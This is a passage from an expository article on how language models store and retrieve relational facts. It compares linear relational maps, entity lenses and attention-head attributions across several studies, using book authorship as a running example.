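The matrix $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$ that keeps only the strongest directions of $W$, because the weak ones mostly add noise. The edit succeeds if the model ranks "guitar" first when given the altered state. For the relations they plotted layer by layer, these edits worked about as well as replacing Davis's state with Stevens's.

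The table gives GPT-J's results beside the faithfulness that Rohweder and colleagues found in OLMo 3 7B, a more recent open model. The last column is only roughly comparable because Rohweder and colleagues included facts the model got wrong, and they chose the layer and $\beta$ separately for each relation, using the same subjects they scored.

| Relation | Faithfulness, GPT-J (%) | Causal effect, GPT-J (%) | Faithfulness, OLMo 3 (%) |
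|---|---|---|---|
| Country to largest city | 92 | 99 | 92 |
| Country to capital | 88 | 99 | 88 |
| Athlete to sport | 76 | 94 | 95 |
| Lead singer to band | 64 | 84 | 86 |
| Country to currency | 58 | 98 | 40 |
| Product to company | 31 | 54 | 68 |
| Company to headquarters | 21 | 49 | 54 |
| Person to mother | 14 | 39 | 7 |
| Person to father | 7 | 28 | 7 |
| Company to chief executive | 6 | 31 | 5 |

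Some of the best results were for grammatical relations, with 98% faithfulness for the comparative forms of adjectives. Faithfulness was also 98% for the gender associated with an occupation, but with only two possible answers, a guess would often be right. GPT-J correctly named about 200 fathers and 90 chief executives, but no linear map reproduced more than a few of those answers. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that the model finds them in a more complicated, non-linear way. They note that the relations with the worst maps tend to have names of people or companies as objects, and suggest that there are too many such names to encode linearly at a single layer.

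None of the 47 relations links a book to its author. Product to company is the closest in meaning, with prompts such as "Siri was created by", but its answers include only 30 companies. The father, mother and chief executive relations have the most similar kind of answer, since their objects are hundreds of different people. Lead singer to band also concerns creative work, but it maps the person to the group and has only 21 facts. These comparisons suggest that a single map for authorship would probably do badly on a broad sample of books, and perhaps much better on a few dozen famous ones.

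These scores may overstate how well the maps predict names, because both studies compare only the first token of the answer. "Mary" would count as correct for both Mary Shelley and Mary Wollstonecraft. In GPT-J, the names of the dataset's 968 distinct fathers begin with only 400 distinct tokens. When Rohweder and colleagues asked OLMo 3 where 91 people had studied, its first token was "University" for 54 of them. Two relations about US presidents at first scored 100% because the model and the map both predicted the space before a year. Moving the space into the prompt lowered the scores to 74% and 79%.

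In the main experiment, seven worked examples came before the subject, so the state at "Miles Davis" could already contain information about the relation being tested. To check whether the maps depended on this information, Hernandez and colleagues also applied them to states from prompts containing only the subject, and faithfulness was similar. This matches Geva and colleagues' account, in which the model enriches a subject's state before it has information about the question.

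The maps can also recover a fact the model fails to output. Given a prompt that twice repeats "The capital city of England is Oslo" and then begins the sentence again, GPT-J almost always continues with "Oslo". Over 11,891 prompts like this, covering many relations, the model ranked the true answer first in 2% of cases. The relevant LRE, applied to the state at the last mention of the subject, ranked it first in 54%. The false statements strongly linked England to Oslo in the prompt, but the subject's state often still contained the right capital in a form the map could extract.

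### Variation with the model, layer and wording

For athletes and their sports, the map in GPT-J works from about layer 7 to layer 17, after which its faithfulness drops sharply. The drop disappears if the prompt omits the words "plays the sport of", so that the answer directly follows the name. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that in late layers the state at the subject stops storing facts and starts predicting the next word, which in the full prompt is "plays". Rewording the relation had little effect, with faithfulness between 84% and 87% across four ways of asking for a capital.

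Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, studied the same kinds of variation with a different method, which replaces the Jacobian with a trained probe. They first put a question to the model about a sentence, for example whether it is in the past, present or future tense, and record the probability of each permitted answer. They then give the model the sentence alone, with no question, and train a linear probe on its hidden state to reproduce those probabilities. The training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

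$$D = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability the model gives answer $y$ when asked, and $q(y)$ is the probe's estimate. The divergence is zero only if the two are equal for every answer. This is a stricter standard than faithfulness, which requires only that the top answers match.

The experiments tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion on four properties of a sentence: its language, its tense, whether it states an opinion, and whether it is true. These properties describe whole sentences and have between 2 and 20 possible answers, so they are very different from relations between two entities. In the middle layers, the probe's agreement with the model on a sentence's language, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.98 for Llama and 0.62 for Gemma. For tense and truth, it was about 0.9 or higher in both models. On opinions, Llama's answers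 were no better than always choosing the more common label, yet the probe matched those answers with a score of 0.88. A linear map can therefore predict a model's answer even when that answer is wrong.

In Llama, the probe could predict answers about language and tense from the early layers, but it predicted answers about opinion and truth best from the middle layers. When the researchers changed the permitted answers on truth from "Yes" and "No" to "True" and "False" or "Valid" and "Invalid", Llama's results barely changed, while Gemma's varied considerably, most of all in early layers. Asking about the language of a sentence in Italian instead of English lowered the probe's scores in both models.

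Valer and colleagues ran an LRE on the same questions, and it came close to their probe only for truth. It failed on tense, which the probe predicted very well. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the LRE needed a different prompt, and under that prompt Gemma kept answering "Arabic" or "Swahili" whatever the language. But the result weakens the argument that a computation must be non-linear if an LRE fails to capture it. An LRE that averages eight Jacobians may miss a linear pattern that a probe trained on thousands of sentences can find. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection for facts about entities in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, based on probes for relations including a film's director and screenwriter. However, a trained probe may find a pattern that the model doesn't use.

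### Turning a map into a direction

An LRE is a map for a whole relation. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2024), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, use it to find something more specific, a direction among subject states for a single concept such as "located in France". A concept here is a relation together with one object. They take the model's state for the object "France", run it backwards through the map for "located in", and scale the result to length 1:

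$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{W^{\dagger}(\mathbf{o} - \mathbf{b})}{\lVert W^{\dagger}(\mathbf{o} - \mathbf{b})\rVert}$$

If they have several examples of cities in France, they average the results before scaling. To classify a new city, they take the dot product of its state with each country's direction and pick the country with the highest result. To change the model's answer for London from England to France, they subtract the England direction from London's state and add the France direction.

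The direction an ordinary probe finds may reflect a feature that merely correlates with the concept. Chanin and colleagues instead start from slopes that measure how the subject's state affects the output, so a feature with no influence on the answer should contribute little to their direction.

Their comparison supports this. They set their directions against a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, trained on the same kind of hidden states:

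| | Llama 2 7B, inverted map | Llama 2 7B, classifier | GPT-J, inverted map | GPT-J, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct object (%) | 81 | 73 | 81 | 75 |
| Successful edits (%) | 78 | 69 | 84 | 76 |

An edit counted as successful here if the new object became more probable than the original. The advantage in editing was statistically significant in both models, but the advantage in classification was significant only in Llama 2 and varied in GPT-J with the random split of the data. Part of the gain in Llama 2 came from two changes to the original method. Chanin and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of an object's name, which accommodates multi-token names such as "Costa Rica", and took the object's state from layer 21 instead of the last layer. Without these changes, accuracy was 74%, about the same as the classifier's.

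One result from Chanin and colleagues shows that a map computed from a single fact can be useful for other objects of the same relation, which would be surprising if each fact were a separate link between two names. They used such maps to find directions for various concepts. The directions classified 31% of subjects correctly when the fact involved the same object as the concept, such as a fact about Paris for "located in France", and 69% when it involved a different object, such as a fact about a city in China. Chanin and colleagues can't fully explain the difference.

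The method needs at least two subjects for each object, one to find the direction and another to test it, so Chanin and colleagues left out one-to-one relations such as capitals. Authorship would often qualify, since one could compute a direction for "written by Mary Shelley" from *Frankenstein* and check whether it picks out *The Last Man*. Such a test would have to exclude lucky guesses. GPT-J correctly names Clint Eastwood as the father of "Sam Eastwood", but it gives the same answer for almost any made-up person with that surname. Chanin and colleagues think such cases hurt their results, because the model can produce the right name without representing the fact.

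### Linear maps and co-occurrence in training text

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) examined whether training data could explain why some relations have good maps and others do not. They used GPT-J and two models from the OLMo family, which has public training text, and counted how often the subject and object of each fact appeared together, covering 25 of the factual relations. Maps tended to have larger causal effects for relations whose pairs co-occurred more often on average, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was lower for the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) and of the object alone (0.59).

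They also looked for the co-occurrence count above which maps are almost always good, with an average causal effect of more than 90%. Pairs in a relation had to co-occur about 1,100 times on average for GPT-J, 2,000 times for OLMo 7B and 4,400 times for OLMo 1B. The smallest model needed the most exposure, although three models are too few to establish a trend. The stage of training made little difference. Relations with frequent pairs already had good maps after 41 billion tokens, 2% of the way through training.

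Recall and linearity usually went together, but not always. Given a few examples, OLMo 7B could name a star's constellation 84% of the time, but the causal effect of the linear map for this relation was only 44%. Stars and their constellations co-occurred 21 times on average. So a model can learn a rare fact well enough to state it without having a good linear map for the relation.

A later result suggests that the link with co-occurrence is weaker. In OLMo 3, Rohweder and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.46 between co-occurrence and faithfulness, compared with 0.57 for the frequency of the object alone. Their own predictor, a readout of the subject's state that ignores the relation, had a correlation of 0.74. They measured map quality and counted differently from the earlier study, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

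These findings don't clearly favour the association hypothesis, even though linear maps work best where subject and object are most strongly associated. Merullo and colleagues count co-occurrences as a proxy for statements of the fact, so their count for "Paris" and "France" includes sentences about the weather as well as sentences about the capital. When a pair appears together often, a model has more chances to learn both the specific fact and the loose link. The researchers also didn't change the training text to see whether the maps changed, so the correlation doesn't establish that co-occurrence causes good maps.

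The maps are evidence against the simplest form of the generic-association hypothesis, which predicts the same answer to every question about France. In GPT-J, the maps for capital, currency and language all take a country's hidden state as input, but they produce different answers. These match the model's own correct answers for 88%, 58% and 88% of countries, respectively.

They don't rule out the more flexible form, in which the words of the question have associates of their own. A model scores each candidate answer $o$ by multiplying its final state by a fixed vector $\mathbf{u}_o$ for that word. Leaving aside a final normalisation, the score from an LRE for relation $r$ is therefore

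$$\mathbf{u}_o\cdot(\beta W_r\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}_r) = \beta\,\mathbf{u}_o\cdot W_r\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{u}_o\cdot\mathbf{b}_r$$

The last term depends only on the relation and the object, like $B(r, o)$, the association between the words of a question and an answer. If the matrix $W_r$ were the same for every relation, the other term would depend only on the subject and the object, like $A(s, o)$, and the LRE would be only a sum of two associations. It could find the capital of France by combining "things linked with France" with "names of capitals", but it would fail the test with the Shelleys' two books.

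High faithfulness doesn't show that a map is specific to its relation, because the test evaluates each relation separately. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik et al., 2025) applies each map to the subjects of other relations and concludes that the maps extract shared properties, such as "the country of X", rather than encode distinct relations.

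## Whether the linear maps encode relations or shared properties

Many maps give right answers for relations other than their own, which a map that encodes only one relation should not do. The relations whose maps are interchangeable tend to have a broad property in common, such as a country or a gender, so Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract that property. On this reading, the map for "city in country" returns the country associated with the subject, whether the subject is a city, a landmark or a language, and doesn't represent how a city is connected to a country.

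Applied to linear maps, the property hypothesis predicts the same name for the author of the preface to *Frankenstein* as for the author of the novel.

### Applying each map to every other relation

Christ and colleagues call their test cross-evaluation. Let $f_j$ be the map for relation $j$, let $S_l$ be the set of subjects of relation $l$, and let $o_l(s)$ be the first token of the true object for subject $s$. The score of map $j$ on relation $l$ is the share of subjects for which the two agree:

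$$F_{j,l} = \frac{1}{|S_l|}\sum_{s \in S_l}\mathbf{1}\big[f_j(s) = o_l(s)\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In a square table of the scores, the diagonal ($j = l$) contains each map's score on its own relation. The other scores would be close to zero if every map were specific to its relation. If maps extract properties instead, related relations should form blocks of high scores.

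Christ and colleagues also call this score faithfulness, but they compare the map's output with the true answer, whereas Hernandez and colleagues compare it with the model's own answer. A high score on their version therefore shows that the subject's state contains the true answer in a linear form, but not that the model would have given that answer.

Christ and colleagues ran the test mainly on GPT-J and repeated it on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX 20B. Their first dataset was the 47 relations from Hernandez and colleagues. Most maps did best on their own relation, and Christ and colleagues describe the table of scores as nearly diagonal, although several scores on other relations exceeded 0.7. Some of the overlap had nothing to do with meaning. For example, the map for the first letter of a word also worked for superlatives, probably because an adjective and its superlative often begin with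 the same token.

The clearest blocks come from a second collection of 79 relations, which Christ and colleagues designed to overlap. One block contains relations that link cities, landmarks, languages and personal names to countries. In another, the maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a personal characteristic and a university degree all scored around 0.65 on one another's subjects. The occupation map scored higher on characteristics than the characteristic map did. A third block contains relations whose answer appears in the subject, such as a theorem and the mathematician it is named after, or a book and its film adaptation. A map that repeats part of its input works for all of these. It could take *Frankenstein* the novel to *Frankenstein* the film without any information about adaptation.

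Some of the blocks the researchers expected did not appear. Maps for age relations, such as an animal's young and a famous person's age at death, did not work on one another's subjects at all. The gender relations split into two groups, one for roles such as occupations and one for people's names, including those of authors, scientists and actors. A common theme is therefore not enough to make two maps interchangeable.

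The first step of the argument is open to objection, because a landmark is in a country in much the same sense as a city is. If the map for cities returns "France" for the Eiffel Tower, it may simply be applying the location relation to a new kind of subject, as a representation of that relation should. Distinguishing a relation from a property requires two relations that have the same subjects and the same kind of answer but different correct answers.

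The relations for the inside and outside colours of fruit come closest to this in the collection. Each map scored only about 0.3 on its own relation, and about the same on the other. This only weakly supports the property reading, because neither map works well and some fruits are the same colour inside and out. The gender results are also hard to interpret, because there are only two possible answers.

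### Compression and new relations

The maps also compress well, which was the observation that led Christ and colleagues to look for overlap. A hidden state in GPT-J has 4,096 numbers, so one matrix has about 16.8 million entries and 47 matrices have about 788 million. The researchers replaced all of them with a single tensor network, a formula that builds every relation's matrix from the same parts. The simpler of their two versions is equivalent to

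$$W_r = P_o\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{m} c_k(r)\,T_k\Big)P_s^{\top}$$

Here $P_s^{\top}$ shrinks the subject's state to a short vector, a weighted sum of $m$ small matrices $T_k$ transforms that vector, and $P_o$ expands the result to full size. Only the weights $c_k(r)$ differ between relations, and the network computes them from a vector for the relation. With short vectors of 100 numbers and $m = 4$, the network has $4{,}096 \times (100 + 100 + 4) + 4 \times 100 \times 100 = 875{,}584$ parameters.

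Networks with fewer than a million parameters scored higher than the original maps, which averaged 0.41. The networks had an advantage, because they learned directly from the true answers to a large set of facts, while each original map used eight examples. A network of this size also has about 80 parameters for each of the roughly 11,000 facts in the collection, so it could have memorised some of them. On subjects not in its training data, it did at least as well in 34 of the 47 relations as a baseline that always gives the relation's most common answer.

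Compression is poor evidence for shared properties. Christ and colleagues found that the maps for the 47 relations compressed well, even though the relations overlap little in the cross-evaluation. The maps also compressed better than when a simplified matrix was trained for each relation separately. Christ and colleagues infer that the maps share some mathematical structure even when the relations are unrelated in meaning.

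They next tested whether a network could produce a map for a relation outside its training set. They tried 20 such relations from the larger collection. The network did better than always guessing the most common answer on 15 of them, and better than the original type of map on 12. But it did well only on relations so similar to a training relation that the two maps were practically interchangeable. This fits the property reading, since the network seems to have found the right property and nothing more specific.

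Arithmetic gave a very different result. Christ and colleagues made 50 relations such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 3", trained the network on three quarters of them, and got an average score of 0.96 on the rest. Under these two relations, 13 leads to 19 and 10 respectively, so a map that extracted some general property of 13 would fail. Linear maps can therefore be specific to a relation. The success probably depends on how regular these relations are, because adding 6 lies between adding 5 and adding 7, while nothing similar connects writing a book, editing it and writing its preface.

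A relation can also be too broad for one map. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divided the relation between a product and its maker, fitting one map for car makers and another for software and technology companies. Both did slightly better than a single map for all products. The categories in a database need not match those in a model. "Author" might also cover several maps, perhaps one for novels and another for scientific papers.

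### A readout that ignores the relation

Rohweder and colleagues argue instead that whether a relation has a good map depends mostly on what the subject's state already contains. They test this with a readout that uses no information about the relation.

They call the readout an entity lens. Like an LRE, it uses averaged Jacobians, but it takes them from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", where the braces stand for the subject's name. Let $J_i$ be the Jacobian for reference subject $i$, which is of the same type as the subject being studied, such as another country. For a subject with state $\mathbf{s}$ and $n$ reference subjects, the lens has two versions:

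$$\mathrm{NEL}(\mathbf{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i\,\mathbf{s} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CEL}(\mathbf{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i(\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{s}_i)$$

The noncontrastive version (NEL) gives words the model is likely to produce about the subject. The contrastive version (CEL) removes what the subject shares with the reference subjects. For Russia, CEL should favour "vodka" and "Kremlin" over "Europe", which applies equally to Spain and Italy.

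This subtraction can also remove the answer. The researchers applied the contrastive lens to 61 French speakers and checked where it ranked the word "French". The median rank was 47 when the eight reference people were not French, and 665 when they were. With the noncontrastive lens, the rank hardly depended on the reference people.

To score a relation $r$, Rohweder and colleagues look up where the lens ranks the model's own answer in the whole vocabulary:

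$$A_r = -\operatorname{median}\,\log_{10}(\text{rank})$$

In OLMo 3 7B, the score is −0.85 for a country's capital (a median rank of about 7), −3.71 for a person's father (about 5,100), and −4.50 for a company's chief executive (about 32,000).

Across 28 relations whose subjects are named entities, the contrastive score had a rank correlation of 0.7355 with the faithfulness of the LRE. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when the researchers left out each type of subject in turn, so it doesn't depend on any one type, such as people or countries. The table gives the correlations for all seven models tested. The last column gives them for the logit lens, a simpler readout that applies the model's output step directly to the subject's state.

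| Model | Contrastive lens | Noncontrastive lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The correlation is positive in every model but much weaker in some than in others, and in two models the simpler readout did better. The wording of the neutral prompt also affects the result. For Qwen3 8B Base, the original wording gave a correlation of only 0.34, and the figure in the table comes from a version with a line break in front. Across eight wordings, the correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.73.

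Rohweder and colleagues think the underlying factor is salience, meaning how readily the subject evokes the object. As a separate check, they let the model write freely about each subject and counted how often it mentioned the right object. It mentioned a city's country 96% of the time, a country's capital 29% and a person's father 11%. Across 14 relations, this rate had a correlation of 0.57 with how often the lens ranked the right object in its top five.

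Salience in this sense is close to association, $A(s, o)$, because it doesn't depend on the relation. The maps may still contain more than associations, because the lens predicts which relations have good maps but is much worse at predicting which facts within a relation a map will get right. Within relations, the median correlation was 0.235, and for some relations it was negative.

Some of these failures occur because several things share a name. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the lens ranked a fragment of "whistleblowing" first, apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for that subject. Ambiguous book titles such as *Frankenstein* would probably cause the same problem.

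### The number of possible answers and the first token

The entity lens is least accurate for relations with very few or very many possible answers. Rohweder and colleagues measure the range of answers by cardinality, the average number of subjects that share an object. Cardinality is 189 for landmarks and their continents, and 1.0 for people and their fathers, since almost everyone in the data has a different father.

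When a relation has few possible answers, a map can be faithful without extracting much from the subject. The maps were more faithful than the lens score predicted by 24 percentage points for continents and 29 points for the gender of a name. Merullo and colleagues left continents out of their analysis because 74% of the landmarks in the data are in Antarctica, so a map that always returned "Antarctica" would appear faithful.

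At the other extreme, the maps for father, mother and chief executive were 38, 30 and 26 points less faithful than predicted, even though the lens scores for these relations were already low.

Common answers inflate many scores but don't account for all of the maps' success. Lu and colleagues measured the faithfulness of linear maps in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over 28 relations, the maps matched the model 53 to 56% of the time, while always giving a relation's most common first token matched it about 20% of the time. Cardinality doesn't explain the correlation between the lens and the maps either. When Rohweder and colleagues controlled for cardinality in OLMo 3, the correlation rose slightly, to 0.757.

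Having a unique object for every subject also doesn't by itself make a map fail. The relations between countries and capitals and between lead singers and their bands both have a cardinality of 1.0, yet both have good maps in OLMo 3. Both have fewer than 25 subjects, and the lens typically ranked the right answer within the top few dozen words. The relations with failing maps have hundreds of different objects, which are rarely what the subject is known for.

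Universities seem to be an exception, with a map 26 points more faithful than predicted even though few people in the data share a university. The cause is first-token scoring, under which the map's output often matches the model's only on the word "University". People's names are even more prone to this problem. Rohweder and colleagues found that 61% of mothers, 58% of fathers and 45% of universities share their first token with another object of the same relation.

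One way to avoid the problem is to decode the whole name. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, trained a vector that prompts a model to write out an entity's full name from a single hidden state. Their tool, also called the Entity Lens, works differently from the one in Rohweder and colleagues' study. It recovered up to 65% of names exactly, compared with 9% for arbitrary sequences of three tokens. Morand and colleagues also combined it with linear maps from subjects to objects. A similar test for authorship could score authors' full names.

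### Exchanging the matrices of two relations

Cross-evaluation applies a whole map to new subjects, so it can't show whether the matrix or the constant makes the map specific. Rohweder and colleagues separated the two. They took two relations with the same subjects and put the matrix of one, $W_{r'}$, into the map of the other while keeping the original constant $\mathbf{b}_r$:

$$\text{original: } \beta W_r\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}_r \qquad\qquad \text{exchanged: } \beta W_{r'}\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}_r$$

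The first pair of relations was a country's capital and its largest city, tested on 22 countries where these differ and where OLMo 3 answers both questions correctly. Australia's capital, for example, is Canberra, and its largest city is Sydney. When the capital map is given the largest-city matrix but keeps its own constant, it should return "Sydney" if the matrix carries the relation and "Canberra" if the constant does. The second pair was an athlete's sport and playing position, tested on 24 athletes.

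They also tried replacing the term $\beta W_r\mathbf{s}$ with the noncontrastive entity lens, the matrix for a country's currency, or the entity lens for a different subject, and they tried removing the term. The table shows how many correct answers each combination gave with $\beta = 3$.

| Question | Subjects | Own matrix | Paired relation's matrix | Entity lens | Currency matrix | Constant alone | Lens for another subject |
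|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Playing position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | – | 7 | 6 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | – | 6 | 3 |

The capital map gave 12 correct capitals with either matrix, and 11 of the 12 were the same. The constant alone gave none, so it doesn't simply contain the answers. The first term supplies information about the country, while the constant determines whether the answer is the capital or the largest city. The result was less clear for the largest-city map, where swapping the matrix reduced the number of largest cities from 12 to 8.

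These numbers are small, and the researchers chose $\beta = 3$ after seeing earlier results that included some of the same subjects. But the pattern was stable when they recomputed the constant from 500 random sets of reference subjects. Across these sets, the capital map averaged 10.7 right answers with its own matrix and 9.7 with the other.

The result counts against a simple version of the property reading. If both maps extracted only "a city in country X", they would return the same city, but the constant makes their outputs differ. The result is consistent with a modified version in which the matrix extracts a broad property and the constant narrows it down. Because the relations in each pair are similar, this version also predicts that their matrices should be interchangeable. It also fits the weaker result for the currency matrix, which halved the number of correct capitals.

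Rohweder and colleagues considered a harder pair of relations, a person's father and a person's mother, which share 748 subjects and have the same kind of answer. They could not use this pair because neither map gave the right name often enough for swapping the maps to be informative.

If a single matrix can serve several relations, their maps reduce to the sum of two associations, $A(s, o) + B(r, o)$, which cannot pass the test with the Shelleys' two books. Such a sum can still rank Canberra above Sydney if the constant, $B(r, o)$, gives higher scores to the names of capitals. Sports and positions are easier still to tell apart, because "goalkeeper" is never the name of a sport. The constant therefore carries information about the relation, but not necessarily about any particular fact.

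Some of the errors also look like associations. The maps returned Paris for both Ivory Coast and Morocco, Geneva for Switzerland, and the country's own name for some others. OLMo 3 itself answered correctly for all 22 countries, so its full computation must use something the linear maps leave out.

### What the two studies predict for authorship

Neither study includes a relation from a book to its author, so applying their results to authorship is an inference. The maps for fathers and chief executives were poor, which suggests that a single map for authorship would also do badly on a broad sample of books. The low cardinality of authorship is another reason to expect this, because few books share an author. Many authors have written several books, which raises the cardinality a little, but probably not enough to change the outcome.

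Salience could matter more. People are seldom known for who their father is, while a famous novel often brings its author to mind. If Rohweder and colleagues are right, a map for authorship should work much better for *Frankenstein* than for an obscure novel, even if the model can name both authors. One could test this by checking how highly the entity lens ranks "Mary" after "Frankenstein is known for", though the first name alone would be weak evidence.

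A map might also give the right kind of answer but the wrong person. Lu and colleagues measured how much closer a map brings the subject's vector to the direction of the object's vector, averaging over all the tokens of the object's name. The scores for fathers (0.69) and chief executives (0.62) were lower than the score for the country of a landmark (0.94) but far from zero, even though maps for the first two relations almost never reproduce the exact name. Part of the improvement may come from moving the vector towards people's names in general. A map for authorship could do the same and return a plausible writer who did not write the book.

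Better training might raise the scores. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on 442 films and 12 relations, including director and screenwriter, in five models. They measured accuracy by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a correct answer ranked first, 1/2 for one ranked second, and so on. The probes scored 0.44 on films, the lowest of five categories, and 0.69 on people. The film average includes easier relations such as original language, so the score for directors alone could be lower. The probes also predict only the first token of each answer.

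The crucial comparison for the property reading is between the map from a book to its author and the map from a book to the person who wrote its preface. Christ and colleagues' conclusion implies that the two maps would be largely interchangeable, since both lead from a book to someone who wrote part of it. Rohweder and colleagues' result suggests that the maps' constants could still distinguish them, as they distinguish capitals from largest cities. But the constants may distinguish those only because capitals are a recognisable group of cities. Most people who write prefaces also write books, so a constant would do little to separate the two groups of names.

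Even a constant that made Percy Shelley the more likely preface writer would do so for every book, including *Posthumous Poems*, whose preface Mary Shelley wrote. Getting both of the Shelleys' books right would therefore require different matrices for the two relations. Researchers could test this by fitting both maps to books whose author and preface writer are different people, exchanging the matrices and scoring full names. They would first need enough books for which the model itself can name both people.

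## How the relation named in the prompt selects one attribute

The words that name the relation come after the title, so the hidden state at the end of "Frankenstein" has to support any question about the book. Suppose this state holds several attributes, including Mary Shelley, James Whale and Geneva, where part of the story takes place. The words "was written by" must then select one. They might do this by addition, raising the scores of all writers so that the name with the highest combined score from the title and the relation is chosen. Or they might act as a switch that lets only one part of the stored information through. Of the two, only a switch could get both of the Shelleys' books right.

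### Adding evidence from the subject and the relation

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that the relation selects an attribute mostly through addition. They studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as a player's sport and a landmark's country, but not authorship. They kept only prompts for which the model ranked the right answer among its top ten words.

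Because the residual stream is a sum, a candidate word's score is also a sum, apart from the final normalisation, with one term for each component. With $\mathbf{u}_o$ again standing for the fixed vector of word $o$, the term for attention head $h$ splits further by the position $j$ that the head reads:

$$\mathrm{score}_h(o) = \sum_j \mathbf{u}_o\cdot W_{O,h}\,\mathrm{Attn}_h(t,j)\,V_h(j)$$

For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", this gives the part of the score for "basketball" that a head draws from the name and the part it draws from "plays the sport of". Chughtai and colleagues called a head a subject head if the name contributed over ten times as much to the right answer's score as the relation's words did, and a relation head if the reverse. They called the remaining heads mixed. The table gives the share of the right answer's score that came from each kind of component, except for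 a few components that lowered the score.

| Component | Share of score | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 18% | Attributes of the subject, whatever the question |
| Relation heads | 24% | Answers of the right type, whoever the subject is |
| Mixed heads | 27% | Both |
| MLPs at the final position | 30% | Answers of the right type |

Subject heads often promote attributes other than the one requested. For example, one promoted "basketball" even when the prompt was "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads, by contrast, promote many sports or many countries without favouring the correct one. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the top five relation heads with outputs from a prompt about a different player, the model was no worse on average at naming the original player's sport.

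The model's top-ranked words include both kinds of error. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", it ranked "France" first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third. "Belgium" is the right type of answer, a country, but for the wrong landmark. "Paris" gives the tower's city instead of its country.

The combination works even though each part is unreliable. Chughtai and colleagues compare it to a test for divisibility by 6 that adds 1 if the number is even, adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and subtracts 1.5. The result is positive only for multiples of 6, though neither condition alone identifies them.

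The same thing could happen with *Frankenstein*. The scores in this example are invented:

| Candidate | From "Frankenstein" | From "was written by" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Jane Austen | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| James Whale | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Geneva | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The relation alone would favour Austen, the more famous novelist, but the total favours Shelley. If these were the only candidates, the model would give Shelley a probability of about 86% and Austen about 12%. With "was directed by" instead, the relation might add 3 to Whale and nothing to the others, giving Whale the highest total, 7, with the next candidate at 5.

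The sum gives a wrong answer when one source adds too little. If the title of an obscure novel adds only 2 to its real author's score and "was written by" adds 1, the author's total is 3, and the model outputs Austen, whose total is 6. If "was directed by" adds only 0.5 to Whale's score, the model names Mary Shelley as the film's director.

A more basic failure occurs when two relations have the same kind of answer. Suppose "Frankenstein" adds 5 to Mary Shelley's score and 3 to Percy Shelley's, and a question about the preface adds 3 to each. Mary then scores 8 and Percy 6, although Percy wrote the preface. Having preface questions add 6 to Percy's score would correct this, but they would also add 6 for *Posthumous Poems*, whose preface Mary wrote. Any score of the form $A(s, o) + B(r, o)$, a sum of two associations, has this limitation.

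The ten relations in the study hardly test this weakness. A basketball player has one sport, one league and one country, so knowing the type of answer is enough to pick the right attribute. The finding that models add up evidence for such questions doesn't show that they would do the same for questions about authors and preface writers.

Addition may also not be the whole mechanism in larger models. In Pythia-6.9b, one head promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while reading only the words "plays the sport of". When the researchers blocked attention from those words to the player's name, the head promoted the same sports for every player. So information about the player had already reached the relation's words. Later layers could combine it with the relation there in a way that isn't simple addition, but the experiment doesn't show whether they do.

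### Selecting one part of the bundle

Ravfogel and colleagues show that a small transformer can use a switch instead. Their setting has $N$ subjects and $R$ relations. Each relation randomly assigns every subject a different attribute, and all the relations use the same $N$ attributes. The same attribute can therefore be the correct answer for several relations, just as Mary Shelley can be both an author and a preface writer.

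Their Theorem 4.1 states that a one-layer transformer can answer every such question correctly if each token's initial vector, or embedding, has

$$d = 6R\log_2 N + 1$$

numbers and the width of the MLP grows in proportion to $R\log N$. The proof constructs the network explicitly. Each attribute gets a code, a list of $6\log_2 N$ numbers that are all 1 or −1. A subject's embedding consists of the codes for its $R$ answers, one after another in a fixed order, followed by a 0. The embedding for relation number $j$ consists of zeros followed by $j$. Attention adds the two embeddings, and the MLP then calculates

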